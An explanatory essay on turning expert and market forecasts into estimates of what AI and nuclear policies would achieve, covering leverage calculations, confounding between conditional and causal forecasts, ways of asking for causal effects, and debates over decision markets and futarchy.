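The participants' favourite policy was a crisis communications network, an encrypted and damage-resistant system through which the leaders of all nuclear-armed states could speak directly. Many pairs of rivals already have hotlines, but some have ignored calls or cut the line. The median expert thought that the network would reduce the risk by a quarter, and that the funding would raise its chance of adoption from 15% to 25%. The leverage of the $500 million is then

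10 points × 5% × 25% = 0.125 percentage points

or about one chance in 800 of preventing a catastrophe. The superforecasters' medians imply about 0.012 points, a tenth as much, mainly because they thought a catastrophe much less likely to begin with.

The table below shows the same calculation for all six of the study's general policies, using the experts' medians. The last two columns show how many experts ranked each policy in their top three, first as a policy they wanted adopted and then as a use for the $500 million. The experts ranked nine policies, these six and three that were specific to a region.

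| Policy | Cut in risk | Adoption without and with funding | Leverage (points) | Top three to adopt | Top three to fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of accidental-launch risks | 20% | 15%, 30% | 0.150 | 50% | 61% |
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15%, 25% | 0.125 | 58% | 70% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20% | 20%, 30% | 0.100 | 39% | 52% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 10%, 20% | 0.050 | 13% | 11% |
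| Ratification of the test ban treaty | 10% | 6.5%, 10% | 0.018 | 41% | 28% |
| Ban on new fissile material for weapons | 9% | 5%, 6.5% | 0.007 | 28% | 17% |

The reviews have more leverage than the network despite their smaller effect, because the experts expected money to help more in getting the reviews adopted. The gap between wanting a policy and being willing to pay to promote it is clearest for the test ban treaty. More experts wanted the treaty adopted than wanted limits on AI in nuclear command, but far fewer would fund its promotion. The researchers had told participants to consider what difference the money would make, and most seem to have done so.

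The president's authority to launch is the exception, because few experts would fund a change even though its calculated leverage is almost three times that of the test ban. About 8% of the experts thought the change would increase the risk, for example by slowing the American response in a crisis, but a median does not reflect such objections.

### Why multiplying medians is rough

The 0.125 points for the network come from multiplying medians that may come from different experts. Williams and colleagues also calculated how many percentage points the network would take off each expert's own forecast. The median reduction was 0.85 points, compared with 1.25 points if we take a quarter of 5%. The median expert's multiplier for funding was 1.4, which would raise a 15% chance of adoption to 21% instead of 25%. These two figures give a leverage of 6 points × 0.85%, or about 0.05 points, less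 than half the original 0.125.

The choice also affects which policy ranks first. By the second method, the reviews are worth about 0.04 points and rank below the network. Neither method is correct, and as with the biosecurity medians, the analyst should do the whole calculation for each expert before summarising. If the experts who most fear a catastrophe also have the least faith in communication, for instance, the product of the medians will be too high.

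Disagreement among the experts matters more than the method. The middle half of their estimates put the network's reduction in risk between 0.02 and 4.4 percentage points. At 10 points of extra adoption, its leverage would be between 0.002 and 0.44 points. The top of that range is more than two hundred times the bottom, which a funder could not tell from the 0.125 alone.

The inputs have two smaller mismatches. Participants estimated the network's effect as if it would be complete by January 2030, but forecast its adoption by January 2033. If the danger is spread evenly over the years, the later date removes three of the fifteen years of protection before 2045, or a fifth of the benefit. The 5% baseline also already includes a 15% chance that the network exists. Without the network, the risk would be about 5.2%, which raises the leverage only from 0.125 to 0.13 points. With both corrections,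 the leverage is about 0.10 points.

### Adding costs and side effects

Leverage is measured in probability, so it can't show whether a campaign is worth its price. For that, the analyst needs values for the harm and the costs:

Net benefit = change in P(A) × (expected harm avoided − cost of the policy − side effects) − cost of the campaign

The expected harm avoided is the gap between the two forecasts of T times the harm T would cause. The funder pays for the campaign whether or not it succeeds, but society bears the cost of the policy only if governments adopt it.

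If the nuclear network lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 0.125 percentage points, it prevents at least 12,500 expected deaths. The $500 million would then cost at most $40,000 per death prevented. The lower estimate of 0.05 points gives about $100,000, and the superforecasters' medians give about $400,000. Williams and colleagues caution against using their results in this way. Much of the benefit may come from preventing rarer wars that kill far more than 10 million people, which the survey didn't cover separately. The $500 million also pays only for promoting the network, and governments would still have to build and run it.

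A similar calculation for AI could start from Righetti, who equates a rise in the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6% with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damages. A rule that undid half of that rise would be worth $60 billion a year, so a campaign that made the rule 10 percentage points more likely would be worth $6 billion a year before costs. If the rule cost $20 billion a year in compliance and delayed research, a tenth of that would be subtracted, leaving $4 billion. If the rule cost more than $60 billion a year, it would do more harm than good, and the more a campaign raised its chances, the more harm the campaign would do.

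Side effects can be counted twice, because the forecast of T may already include them. In the workshop's forecasts, compute restrictions raised the chance of more than ten frontier AI developers in 2030 from 51% to 68%. By the leverage formula, making the restrictions 10 points more likely would raise that chance by 1.7 points. If extra developers matter only because they would make a race towards T fiercer, a good forecast of T under the restrictions already includes their effect, so it should not be subtracted again. The analyst should count side effects separately only if they matter for reasons other than their effect on T. For example, Aldred warns that export controls on models may hamstring open-source development. That would harm researchers and small companies that rely on open models even if recursive self-improvement never happened.

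A funder who supports several policies can't add up their leverage either. The nuclear experts' median cuts for the six policies add up to 94% of the risk. If each policy cut the risk left by the others by its own percentage, the six together would remove about 65%. The median expert's estimate for all six together was 50%, presumably because some of the policies prevent the same accidents and misunderstandings. Money for a second policy therefore tends to reduce risk by less than the table suggests, and the funder should ask for an estimate of its effect with the first already in place.

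## When the gap between two forecasts is not the policy's effect

Leverage is worth calculating only if the gap between P(T | A) and P(T | not A) is the policy's effect, which it often isn't. In an extreme case from *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, which sells AI-generated forecasts, asked the language model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause over $1 billion in damage if Congress paused frontier training before the end of 2026, and how likely if it didn't. The model gave 62% with a pause and 8% without one.

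In the model's reasoning, a pause had a 1.5% chance because only a severe shock could bring the current Congress and administration to accept one within weeks. Expensive AI disasters are likely in a world that has just had such a shock. The 62% therefore reflects how a pause would come about, and a policymaker can't use it to judge what a pause would do. Most readers would still conclude that a pause makes a disaster about eight times as likely, which the model's reasoning didn't imply. FutureSearch considers the forecast well reasoned and the question flawed.

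### Conditioning and intervening

P(T | A) covers only the possible futures in which governments adopt the policy, while P(T | do(A)) covers all possible futures, with the policy imposed in each. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) illustrates the difference with ice cream sales, which rise in hot weather, as does violent crime. High sales are therefore a sign of more crime, but closing the ice cream shops would not reduce crime.

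To work out the effect of an intervention, Pearl and colleagues draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and then delete every arrow that leads into the policy. Whatever normally prompts the policy no longer matters, because someone has imposed it. The rest of the diagram stays as it was. If S is the only circumstance that affects both adoption and T, the result is

P(T | do(A)) = P(S) × P(T | A, S) + P(not S) × P(T | A, not S)

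This is the adjustment formula. The ordinary conditional probability averages the same two forecasts of T with different weights:

P(T | A) = P(S | A) × P(T | A, S) + P(not S | A) × P(T | A, not S)

The two are equal if S is no more common in the futures with the policy than in general, or if S makes no difference to T once the policy is in force. Deciding the policy by coin toss would guarantee that they are equal. If neither condition holds, S is a confounder, and the connection it creates between A and T is a "back-door path", a route through the diagram that starts with an arrow into A. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) gives the general rule that "doing" is the same as "seeing" among cases alike in circumstances that block every such path. *When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) proves a similar result for predictions over time. Under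 some conditions the difference between two predictions is the average effect of an action, and under others the predictions must first account for background variables.

However, an analyst should not adjust for consequences of the policy. For example, a cap on computing power is meant to slow AI progress. If she compared only futures with equally capable AI, she would remove the benefit she was trying to measure.

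### A policy that seems to double the risk

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI systems will soon show an evident and dangerous capability. Governments adopt a certain policy with probability 60% if they do and 10% if they don't. In the dangerous state, T has a 20% chance with the policy and 30% without it. In the other state, the figures are 2% and 3%. All of these numbers are invented. In 10,000 possible futures, they give:

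| State and policy | Futures | Futures with T | Chance of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger evident, policy | 1,800 | 360 | 20% |
| Danger evident, no policy | 1,200 | 360 | 30% |
| No evident danger, policy | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| No evident danger, no policy | 6,300 | 189 | 3% |

A forecaster who reasons perfectly from this table will answer the conditional pair as follows:

P(T | A) = (360 + 14) / 2,500 = 15.0%

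P(T | not A) = (360 + 189) / 7,500 = 7.3%

The policy appears to double the risk, although it cuts the risk by a third in both states. The reason is that the danger is evident in 72% of the futures with the policy and in only 16% of the futures without it. If someone imposed or blocked the policy from outside, the danger would be evident in 30% of futures either way:

P(T | do(A)) = 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

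P(T | do(not A)) = 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 3% = 11.1%

The policy's effect is a fall of 3.7 percentage points, but the two conditional forecasts show a rise of 7.6. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Pearl and colleagues illustrate it with a drug that helps both men and women but looks harmful when their data are pooled. Adjusting for sex gives a recovery rate of 83% with the drug and 78% without it.

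A much weaker political reaction is enough to hide the policy's benefit. If governments adopted the policy in 20.5% of the dangerous futures instead of 60%, and still adopted it in 10% of the others, both conditional forecasts would be 10.4% and the policy would appear to have no effect.

A danger that everyone already knows about can't mislead in this way. If the danger were evident today, forecasters would give 20% and 30%, and the gap would be the true effect in that state. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an invented example of a US election that has no effect on the chance of a nuclear attack. The chance is 2/7 whichever candidate someone puts into office, but it is 1/3 given that one candidate wins and 1/4 given that the other does, because both the result and the attack are related to whether a hostile foreign leader keeps power. The post's author explains in the comments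 that the problem arises when forecasters expect that, between the forecast and the decision, something will happen that affects both the decision and the outcome. A question about a law in 2029 leaves more time for such an event than a question about a vote next week.

### Alarm that prompts the policy

Alarm causes the error in the invented case, and it also lay behind the AI Pathways forecasts for US compute restrictions by 2025 (30% after a moderate AI catastrophe, 10% otherwise). The workshop's report gives the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 but not by 2025. If the chance by 2025 was 40%, a catastrophe would have happened in 67% of the futures with restrictions and 34% of those without. The gap between forecasts of some graver outcome with and without restrictions would then largely reflect whether a catastrophe had already happened, so restrictions that did a fair amount of good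 could easily look harmful.

### Governments that do other useful things

Confounding can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a cautious government, which would have a 50% chance of passing a licensing law, and a 60% chance of a careless one, which would have a 10% chance. The law has no effect on the risk, but the cautious government also hires good inspectors, funds safety research and answers warnings quickly, so T has a 4% chance under it and an 8% chance under the careless one. The conditional forecasts are then 4.9% with the law and 6.9% without it, so the law seems to remove more than a quarter of the risk.

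*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) describes a real market in which the decision-makers' character could have a similar influence. Traders' prices implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and about 5% if it did not. Escalation from clashes between aircraft probably explains the gap. But the declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to take other dangerous steps.

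The biosecurity forecasts in which two protective measures lowered the annual risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% may have this problem too. One of the measures would require all major economies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Countries that agreed on that would probably also share outbreak data and cooperate on vaccines. Experts who pictured such a world may have credited screening with some of the benefit of this cooperation.

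Even a law that works under a cautious government might not have the same effect if it were imposed on a careless one. Pearl and colleagues note that the do-notation tacitly assumes an intervention has no side effects, and give the counterexample of a patient forced to take a drug despite his religious objections. Similarly, if a court forced an administration to run a licensing scheme, the administration might leave the inspectors' posts empty.

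### Policies that arrive together

Governments often adopt several AI measures at once, so a gap between two forecasts that seems due to one measure may be mostly due to another. The workshop's forecasts for API restrictions are an example.

On the workshop's figures, export controls are present in five out of every seven futures with API restrictions. Recursive self-improvement has a 60% chance in those five and, as the earlier leverage calculation implied, about 84.5% in the other two. Without API restrictions the chance is 90%, so the 23-point gap divides as follows:

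5/7 × (90 − 60) + 2/7 × (90 − 84.5) = 21.4 + 1.6 = 23 points

About 93% of the gap comes from futures that have both policies.

The workshop did not publish this calculation, which treats the medians as the views of one coherent forecaster. If the chance of both policies were 4% instead of 5%, about three quarters of the gap would come from futures with both. If it were 6%, the chance of self-improvement under API restrictions alone would have to be 109%, so the figures would be inconsistent. The exact split is therefore uncertain, but the conclusion that most of the gap comes from futures with both policies is more secure.

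Aldred infers from the forecasts that raising the chance of export controls could also have a large impact. This may be true, but the workshop published no forecast for export controls without API restrictions. On the figures above, the risk is 24.5 points lower with both measures than with API restrictions alone. Export controls might achieve much of this reduction alone, or they might work only in combination with API restrictions, by denying an agent a freely downloadable model once it can no longer call its own API. The five futures could also differ from the two in other ways, since a government that passes both measures is probably more determined.

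### Adoption in anticipation of the outcome

Governments may adopt a policy because they see T coming, or because it has already begun. Dynomight imagines a climate treaty that does nothing. Emissions rise, frightening weather follows, and voters demand the treaty, so emissions are more likely to have risen in the worlds that sign it. The question that Claude Opus 5 answered allows the same pattern, because it doesn't require the $1 billion of damage to come after the pause. The event that caused the damage could also be the shock that brings about the pause.

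Separate time windows for the policy and the outcome remove that possibility, but the policy can still be a response to signs that the outcome is coming. Suppose a classified evaluation in 2028 finds that a company is months away from recursive self-improvement, so the government quickly imposes API restrictions. The restrictions come before self-improvement, as a well-written question requires, but they are also a sign that it was close. Dynomight makes the same point about a market on a company's share price two years after it dismisses its chief executive. The dismissal may reveal that a new owner hates the executive and plans to ruin the company out of spite. The price would then fall even though the executive was terrible.

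Anticipation can also make a very effective policy look useless. Suppose signs of T appear in 10% of futures, and T then has a 50% chance without the policy and 5% with it. In the other futures, T has a 5% chance either way. If governments adopt the policy exactly when the signs appear, both conditional forecasts are 5%. Yet blocking the policy everywhere would raise the overall risk from 5% to 9.5%. A forecaster can't apply the adjustment formula using only what governments actually do, because no government ever sees the signs and fails to act. She has to imagine that case and estimate its risk.

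A published forecast can start this process. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads officials to impose social distancing, which keeps cases down and makes the forecast wrong. Forecasting cases separately for each possible policy avoids this problem. But these conditional forecasts may still influence which policy officials choose, and only the forecast for the chosen policy can be checked against what happens.

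### Adoption as news about the world

A policy can be evidence about facts that legislators cannot change. If the United States and China signed a treaty on mutual transparency about large training runs, a forecaster would learn that inspectors can verify such runs, that the two countries are on better terms than she thought, and that both governments have seen something that worries them. The first two facts would lower her estimate of the risk and the third would raise it, even before she considered whether the treaty worked.

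The question on aligned AGI in the study by McCaslin and colleagues probably had this problem. Assuming that no aligned AGI exists by 2070, superforecasters multiplied their estimate of extinction risk by 0.8 on average, and experts multiplied theirs by 1.5. The superforecasters had probably pictured a world without any AGI, so a reader who took their figure as an effect might mistakenly infer that alignment research is dangerous.

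### Judging the direction of the error beforehand

An analyst can often tell in which direction a confounder will bias the gap before collecting any forecasts. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide for epidemiologists, shows how to do this by putting a sign on each arrow. An arrow gets a plus if increasing the cause never makes the effect less likely, whatever the other circumstances, and a minus if it never makes the effect more likely. The sign of a path is the product of the signs along it. A path has no clear sign if any of its arrows lacks one.

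| Circumstance | Adoption | T | Product | How the policy looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evident danger, or early signs of T | + | + | + | Less helpful than it is |
| Capable or cautious government | + | − | − | More helpful than it is |
| Political will that also brings other useful policies | + | − | − | More helpful than it is |
| Powerful AI companies in a fierce race | − | + | − | More helpful than it is |
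| Treaty that reveals several facts at once | + | ? | ? | Unclear |

The size of the error depends on how much the confounder's frequency differs between futures with and without the policy, and on how much the confounder changes the chance of T. In the invented case, the danger is evident in 72% of futures with the policy, compared with 30% of all futures, and evident danger adds 18 points to the chance of T under the policy. P(T | A) is therefore too high by 0.42 × 18, or 7.6 points. Without the policy, the danger is evident in 16% of futures and adds 27 points, so P(T | not A) is too low by 0.14 × 27, or 3.8 points. Together, these errors add 11.3 points to the gap between the forecasts, which shows a rise of 7.6 points when the policy's effect is a fall of 3.7.

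Another check is to suppose that the policy has no effect and see whether the gap disappears. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* recommends this in its author's comments on the post. If the policy in the invented case did nothing, the two forecasts would still be 22.4% and 7.3%. When a forecaster would give such different figures for a law she knew to be useless, the gap between her forecasts mostly reflects the circumstances in which the law passes.

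Alarm and anticipation would make the workshop's 23-point gap for API restrictions smaller than the policy's true effect, while capable governments and companion policies would make it larger. An analyst who was confident that alarm outweighed the other errors could treat the 23 points as a minimum. The decomposition makes it hard to believe that alarm did outweigh them, since so much of the gap comes from futures that also have export controls.

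### Forecasters who already answer the causal question

These corrections assume that forecasters answered the question as written, and they may not have. FutureSearch observes that people give causal forecasts in conversation without drawing diagrams in their heads. If participants in a workshop meant to find the most useful policies were asked how likely T is "given API restrictions", they would naturally picture the present world with the restrictions added. They might never ask what made Congress pass them. Dynomight raises the related possibility that a gap between market forecasts is causal as long as traders believe there are no hidden common causes, but thinks it dangerous to rely on this.

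If the forecasters did answer causally, the gap is their estimate of the policy's effect, and the analyst should not adjust it. In the invented case, they would give 7.4% with the policy and 11.1% without it, a fall of 3.7 points. An analyst who subtracted another 11.3 points to correct for alarm would conclude that the policy removes 15 points from a risk of 11.1%, which is impossible.

Causal answers don't average to the overall probability of T, so an analyst who has also asked for that probability could use it to check whether forecasters gave causal or literal answers. With a 25% chance of adoption, the literal answers average to the correct 9.2%, and the causal ones to 10.2%. But a one-point difference would be too small to detect with five or six answers, and the workshop's report has no overall forecast of self-improvement to compare with.

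We can't tell from a good record which question a forecaster is answering. Platforms score her against what happens in the worlds where governments adopt the policy, and T happens in 15% of those. If she gives the causal 7.4%, she will score worse than a colleague who answers the question literally and gives 15%. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that predict retail sales. On real data, the most accurate models often got the direction of the price effect wrong. A model trained to minimise its errors learns which sales usually accompany a price, and the retailer may have set that price for reasons that also affect sales. The study tested only statistical models, but forecasters could well learn to do the same from practice on scored questions.

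The workshop mixed professional forecasters, who have this practice, with subject-matter experts, many of whom probably don't. In a small group, mixing the two readings can be worse than using either one. Suppose five people all hold exactly the beliefs in the invented case. If three answer causally and two literally, the medians are 7.4% with the policy and 11.1% without it. If one of the three switches to the literal reading, the medians become 15.0% and 7.3%. The policy then appears to double the risk rather than reduce it by a third, even though all five people's beliefs are unchanged.

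The choice of reading also affects which policy to recommend, and the workshop's published medians fit both readings. The 84.5% for API restrictions alone follows only if participants answered literally, considering the futures in which the restrictions would pass, usually along with export controls. On that reading, API restrictions alone lower the risk by about 5.5 points, and a campaign should aim for both policies or perhaps for export controls. If participants instead imagined adding API restrictions to the world as it was, the restrictions account for 23 points of the package's 30-point reduction, and export controls add only seven.

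## Asking for the effect itself

An analyst who wants P(T | do(A)) can change the question instead of correcting the answers. The available methods range from adding a sentence to the question to controlling the decision itself. To compare them, take this plain conditional pair:

> How likely is an AI system to cause at least $100 billion of damage between 2029 and 2033 if, on 31 December 2028, a US federal law lets an agency block the release of dangerous AI models? How likely is it if no such law is in force?

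Congress is more likely to pass such a law after a frightening event, so a literal answer to the conditional question mixes the law's effect with the evidence its passage would give that such an event had happened.

### Supposing that someone imposed the policy

The cheapest remedy is to give the policy an origin that has nothing to do with risk:

> Suppose a release-blocking law is in force on 31 December 2028 because a senator obtained it in a trade over farm subsidies. Everything else about AI and politics is as you would otherwise expect. How likely is the damage? Now suppose a similar trade has kept any such law from passing, regardless of what Congress would otherwise have done. How likely is the damage then?

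The analyst needs to rewrite both the question about risk with the policy and the question about risk without it. In the previous section's invented case, a policy that cut the risk by a third seemed to double it. The causal forecasts were 7.4% with the policy and 11.1% without it. If the analyst rewrote only the first question, a perfect forecaster would answer 7.4% with the policy and 7.3% without it, and the policy would look useless, because its absence would still be a sign that nothing alarming had happened.

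Williams and colleagues describe the policy effects in their nuclear study as relative changes in risk "conditional on policy implementation", which fits either reading. Unless participants were also told what to assume about why governments adopted each policy, the 25% reduction in risk that the median expert expected from a crisis communications network may partly reflect the better relations that rivals would need before agreeing to build one.

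Forecasters may not follow the new wording. Some will still wonder what made Congress act. Others will imagine a weaker law unless the question specifies a well-funded agency, because a law passed in a trade over farm subsidies might have few defenders when the agency's budget came up.

Nobody can score the answers, either. If Congress passes the law, it will have had reasons for doing so, and the following years will test only the plain P(T | A). If Congress refuses, nobody will see what the law would have done. A platform therefore has no condition to check, so it can't reward forecasters for good answers or give them feedback on bad ones. The analyst can at least ask the plain pair of questions as well. If a forecaster gives 15% to the plain "if" question and 7.4% to the hypothetical one, the 7.6-point difference is her estimate of how much extra risk the law's passage would signal.

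### Asking within each state of the world

The analyst can instead hold the main common cause fixed:

> How likely is an AI agent acting without authorisation to cause at least $1 billion of damage in the United States by 31 December 2028? If this happens, how likely is the later $100 billion of damage with the law in force, and how likely without it? What are the same two probabilities if it doesn't happen?

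She then averages the forecasts with the adjustment formula, weighting them by the overall chance of the incident rather than its chance given the law. One of the four combinations will occur, so a platform can eventually score the forecast of T for that combination.

Dynomight describes a market version, with a separate price for each combination of whether the chief executive is dismissed and whether there is a recession, but dislikes it. The result depends on how someone codes "recession", and Dynomight thinks it is usually hard and sometimes impossible to control for exactly the right circumstances.

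The coding problem is severe in the invented case because a question writer can't directly observe the confounder, evident danger. Suppose she uses a $1 billion incident as a marker, and it occurs in 60% of the dangerous futures and 5% of the others. After she adjusts for the incident, the forecasts are 13.1% with the policy and 8.6% without it, so the policy still looks harmful. Even if the incident occurred in 90% of the dangerous futures, the forecasts would be 10.0% with the policy and 9.7% without it. Adding more markers helps, but the number of questions grows quickly. Three yes-or-no circumstances have eight possible combinations, and each requires a forecast of T with the policy and another without it, for a total of sixteen.

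### Conditioning on a near-accident

Some real events are close to random. Dynomight reports a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson for a market on the consequences of an election that counts only if the vote is almost tied. For an AI law, a narrow court ruling could serve the same purpose:

> Suppose that Congress passes the release-blocking law in 2027, and that in 2028 the Supreme Court decides a challenge to it by five votes to four, on a point of constitutional procedure. How likely is the damage between 2029 and 2033 if the court upholds the law, and how likely is it if the court strikes the law down?

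Congress has passed the law in both halves of the question, so whatever worried legislators is present in both. The judges' disagreement over procedure probably has little to do with how dangerous AI is. If such a ruling happens, a forecasting platform can score the forecast for the half that applies.

The answer is the law's effect in futures where Congress passes it, which may differ from its effect in general. In the invented case, the danger is evident in 72% of those futures, and the forecasts would be 15.0% with the law and 22.4% without it. That is a fall of about 7.5 points, twice the average effect of 3.7 points. A government that is already alarmed needs the larger figure, but that figure would mislead someone who wants to know what the law would achieve if Congress passed it tomorrow. The relative risk is two thirds in both cases, so the analyst could more safely apply the relative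 risk elsewhere.

A close result can also have consequences itself. Dynomight imagines a candidate who undermines confidence in elections. If he loses narrowly, riots follow and foreign adversaries start wars, so his opponent looks more dangerous than she is. If the court narrowly struck down the AI law, Congress might likewise pass a corrected version within months, and the "if not" half would then reflect a short delay in the law rather than its absence.

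The main practical drawback is that such events are rare. If a one-vote ruling has a 2% chance, the platform will probably discard everyone's forecasts. Legal thresholds would provide more cases. If a law covered models trained with over 10^26 operations, an analyst could ask about models just above and just below that threshold. But companies can deliberately stay below a threshold they know about, so the comparison would be fair only for models they had trained before Congress chose it.

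### Deciding at random

Tossing a coin over the policy would remove the confounding, but someone who decides by coin toss has no use for forecasts. Dynomight's answer is to randomise only occasionally. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and she decides however she likes, with the market prices to guide her. On a 20, the bets count and she tosses a coin. An agency could apply this to AI models:

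> From January 2028, a federal agency reviews every new frontier model before release. It picks one model in twenty at random and tosses a coin to decide whether that model's review lasts 30 days or 90. For a model picked this way, how likely is a serious security flaw to come to light in the six months after release if the coin toss gives 90 days, and how likely is it if the toss gives 30?

The refunds are essential. Suppose that in the invented case governments decided by coin toss 5% of the time, but every bet counted. The forecasts would be 14.2% with the policy and 7.4% without it, so the policy would still seem to almost double the risk. If only the coin-toss cases counted, the forecasts would be the correct 7.4% with the policy and 11.1% without it.

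This method is also much less demanding than a randomised trial. If 2% of models had a serious flaw and the longer review halved that, a conventional trial would need about 2,300 models in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Forecasters need only a credible promise that a coin toss will decide the cases that count. That promise gives them a reason to estimate the effect, although their estimate will be no better than their knowledge.

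Dynomight suggests that a research funder could open markets on the results of a hundred proposed trials, fund a random 5% to settle the bets, and use the prices for the rest to choose another 10% to fund. A funder of AI safety research could do the same with trials of safeguards.

The coin toss can't show what would happen if the agency reviewed every model for 90 days. Companies might then release fewer models or move their launches abroad, and reviewing one model in forty for longer wouldn't reveal either reaction.

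### Putting a market in charge

A decision market is a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each option, whose prices guide the choice. Hanson described the idea in a 1999 article and soon extended it to government under the name futarchy. Voters would decide what they want and how to measure it, and the government would adopt the policies that traders in betting markets expected to do best by that measure. For the AI law, one contract might pay $1 if no $100 billion disaster occurs by the end of 2033, with a refund if Congress rejects the law. A second contract would pay on the same outcome, with a refund if Congress passes the law. Congress would pass the law if the first contract cost more than the second.

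If legislators can ignore the prices, the contracts have the same confounding as any conditional pair. *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) argues that the problem remains even when the prices alone determine the decision and legislators' fears can't affect it. Traders can still learn things before the decision, and the prices they set then determine which bets count.

Dynomight's 2022 post contains a simple version of the argument. Suppose an option goes ahead only if its price ends above 25 cents. The price is 30 cents, and a trader thinks the contract is worth only 20. If she is right, others will probably come to agree, the price will fall below 25, and she will get her money back without a profit. If she is wrong, her bet will stand and she will lose money. Pessimists therefore have little reason to trade, and the price stays too high.

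The 2025 post has a more striking example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 for heads. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the more expensive contract and refunds everyone who bought the other.

Suppose traders will discover which side coin B always lands on before the market closes, and someone buys its contract beforehand for 90 cents. If the coin always lands heads, the price rises to $1, the organiser flips B, and she gains 10 cents. If it always lands tails, the price falls, the organiser flips A, and she gets her 90 cents back. Her expected gain is 59% of 10 cents, or 5.9 cents, and she can't lose. Coin B's contract is therefore worth buying at any price below $1, while coin A's is worth only 60 cents, although A is more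 likely to land heads.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, ran almost exactly this experiment and revealed the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. The site's newsletter reports in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* that coin B quickly rose to about 90%.

The early price did no harm, because nobody acted on it. If the organiser waits to learn whether coin B always lands heads, he flips coin B if it does and coin A otherwise. The chance of heads is then 59% + 41% × 60%, or 83.6%, which is higher than with either coin alone. But anyone who took the early price as coin B's chance of landing heads would have overestimated that chance by 31 percentage points.

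### The replies

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that these prices are biased but thinks the bias is avoidable, because it arises only when information that appears after traders set a price influences the decision. He would therefore announce the time of a decision just before making it, so that traders needn't worry about later news, and would let people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision should come, he would run a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

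Nate Soares gives a different defence in the comments on Dynomight's 2025 post. He argues that a trader might overpay for an option that looks unlikely to win, but shouldn't bid it into the lead unless she believes it is the best. Otherwise, her bid could cause the organiser to choose it, and she would lose money on average. If Soares is right, the market will pick the best option even if it misprices the others.

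His argument works if no news can arrive between the bid and the decision. It fails in a variant of the coin game that Dynomight also proposed, in which the market closes at a random moment, equally likely to fall before or after the truth about coin B comes out. A buyer of coin B then breaks even at 74 cents, so B still beats A. The error can also be much larger than one point. Suppose coin B has only a 45% chance of always landing heads, and a trader bids it into the lead at 61 cents:

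- If the close comes first, the organiser flips coin B and she loses 16 cents on average.
- If the truth comes first, she has a 45% chance of gaining 39 cents and otherwise gets a refund, for an average gain of 17.6 cents.

The two cases are equally likely, so she expects to gain about 0.8 cents, even though her bid may cause the organiser to choose the worse coin. If the close comes first, he flips a coin with a 45% chance of heads instead of one with a 60% chance.

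The Manifold newsletter objects that Dynomight's set-up is artificial because it requires traders to know the exact odds, relevant information to come out before the market closes, and the market's own prices to determine the outcome. The first requirement matters little, since traders with vague beliefs have the same incentive. In AI policy, relevant information normally comes out before the decision, because safety test results and news of accidents keep arriving while a bill is in committee.

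Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula can solve the problem. Suppose a market refunds all bets when the price ends below some level. Two traders who agree about the futures in which the bets count, but disagree about the rest, will pay the same for a contract. Their estimates of the option's overall prospects differ, so nobody can infer either estimate from the price. A commenter found a gap in the first version of the proof, and Dynomight closed it with a stronger assumption. Another commenter pointed out that a decision-maker doesn't need an accurate estimate for each option if the best one ends up with the highest price. This is a fair limit on the proof, but the 45% coin example shows that prices can also rank the options wrongly.

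*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* goes further than Hanson. (EDT, or evidential decision theory, recommends the option whose choice would be the best news.) The post proposes cancelling 99.9% of markets and letting the decision-maker freely use the prices in those markets. In the remaining 0.1%, the bets would count and she would choose at random. This works like Dynomight's die with longer odds, and it does produce prices that reflect each option's causal effect.

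The post proposes making the potential rewards a thousand times larger to answer the usual objection that nobody will study a market with a 99.9% chance of cancellation. A sponsor who would otherwise spend $10,000 on attracting traders could promise $10 million, and an insurer could cover that promise for about $10,010. Another option is to open a thousand markets and let only one count, so that traders can use the same money in all of them. This probably deals with the sponsor's costs. But for a question about AI damage up to 2033, traders would still have to tie up their money for years if the market counted, and would want a return on it.

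The post also claims that real decision-makers are already random enough for ordinary markets to capture some of the causal effect. For example, share prices fell when Donald Trump announced his tariffs, because traders thought he might ignore the markets and keep the tariffs. Some randomness helps, but the 5% calculation above shows that a small amount helps little when every bet counts.

Hanson is right that a price set just before a decision can be trusted if nobody involved knows anything that traders don't. For an AI law, that might be the price in the last hour before a Senate vote, which is too late for a campaigner choosing her priorities a year earlier. Some senators may have seen classified evaluations of AI models, and a government is unlikely to let them bet on what they learned. Dynomight's objection therefore still applies to most forecasts that policy analysts want.

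### Why every option needs a chance

Even experts who already think about effects may have a reason to lie, and randomising solves this problem too. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%, and the manager pays for improvements to the forecast of whoever gets the job. If the expert is honest, B gets the job and she earns nothing. If she instead pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and pays her for improving A's forecast. Similarly, an expert who knows a lot about licensing AI models and little about auditing them would have a reason to understate how well audits work.

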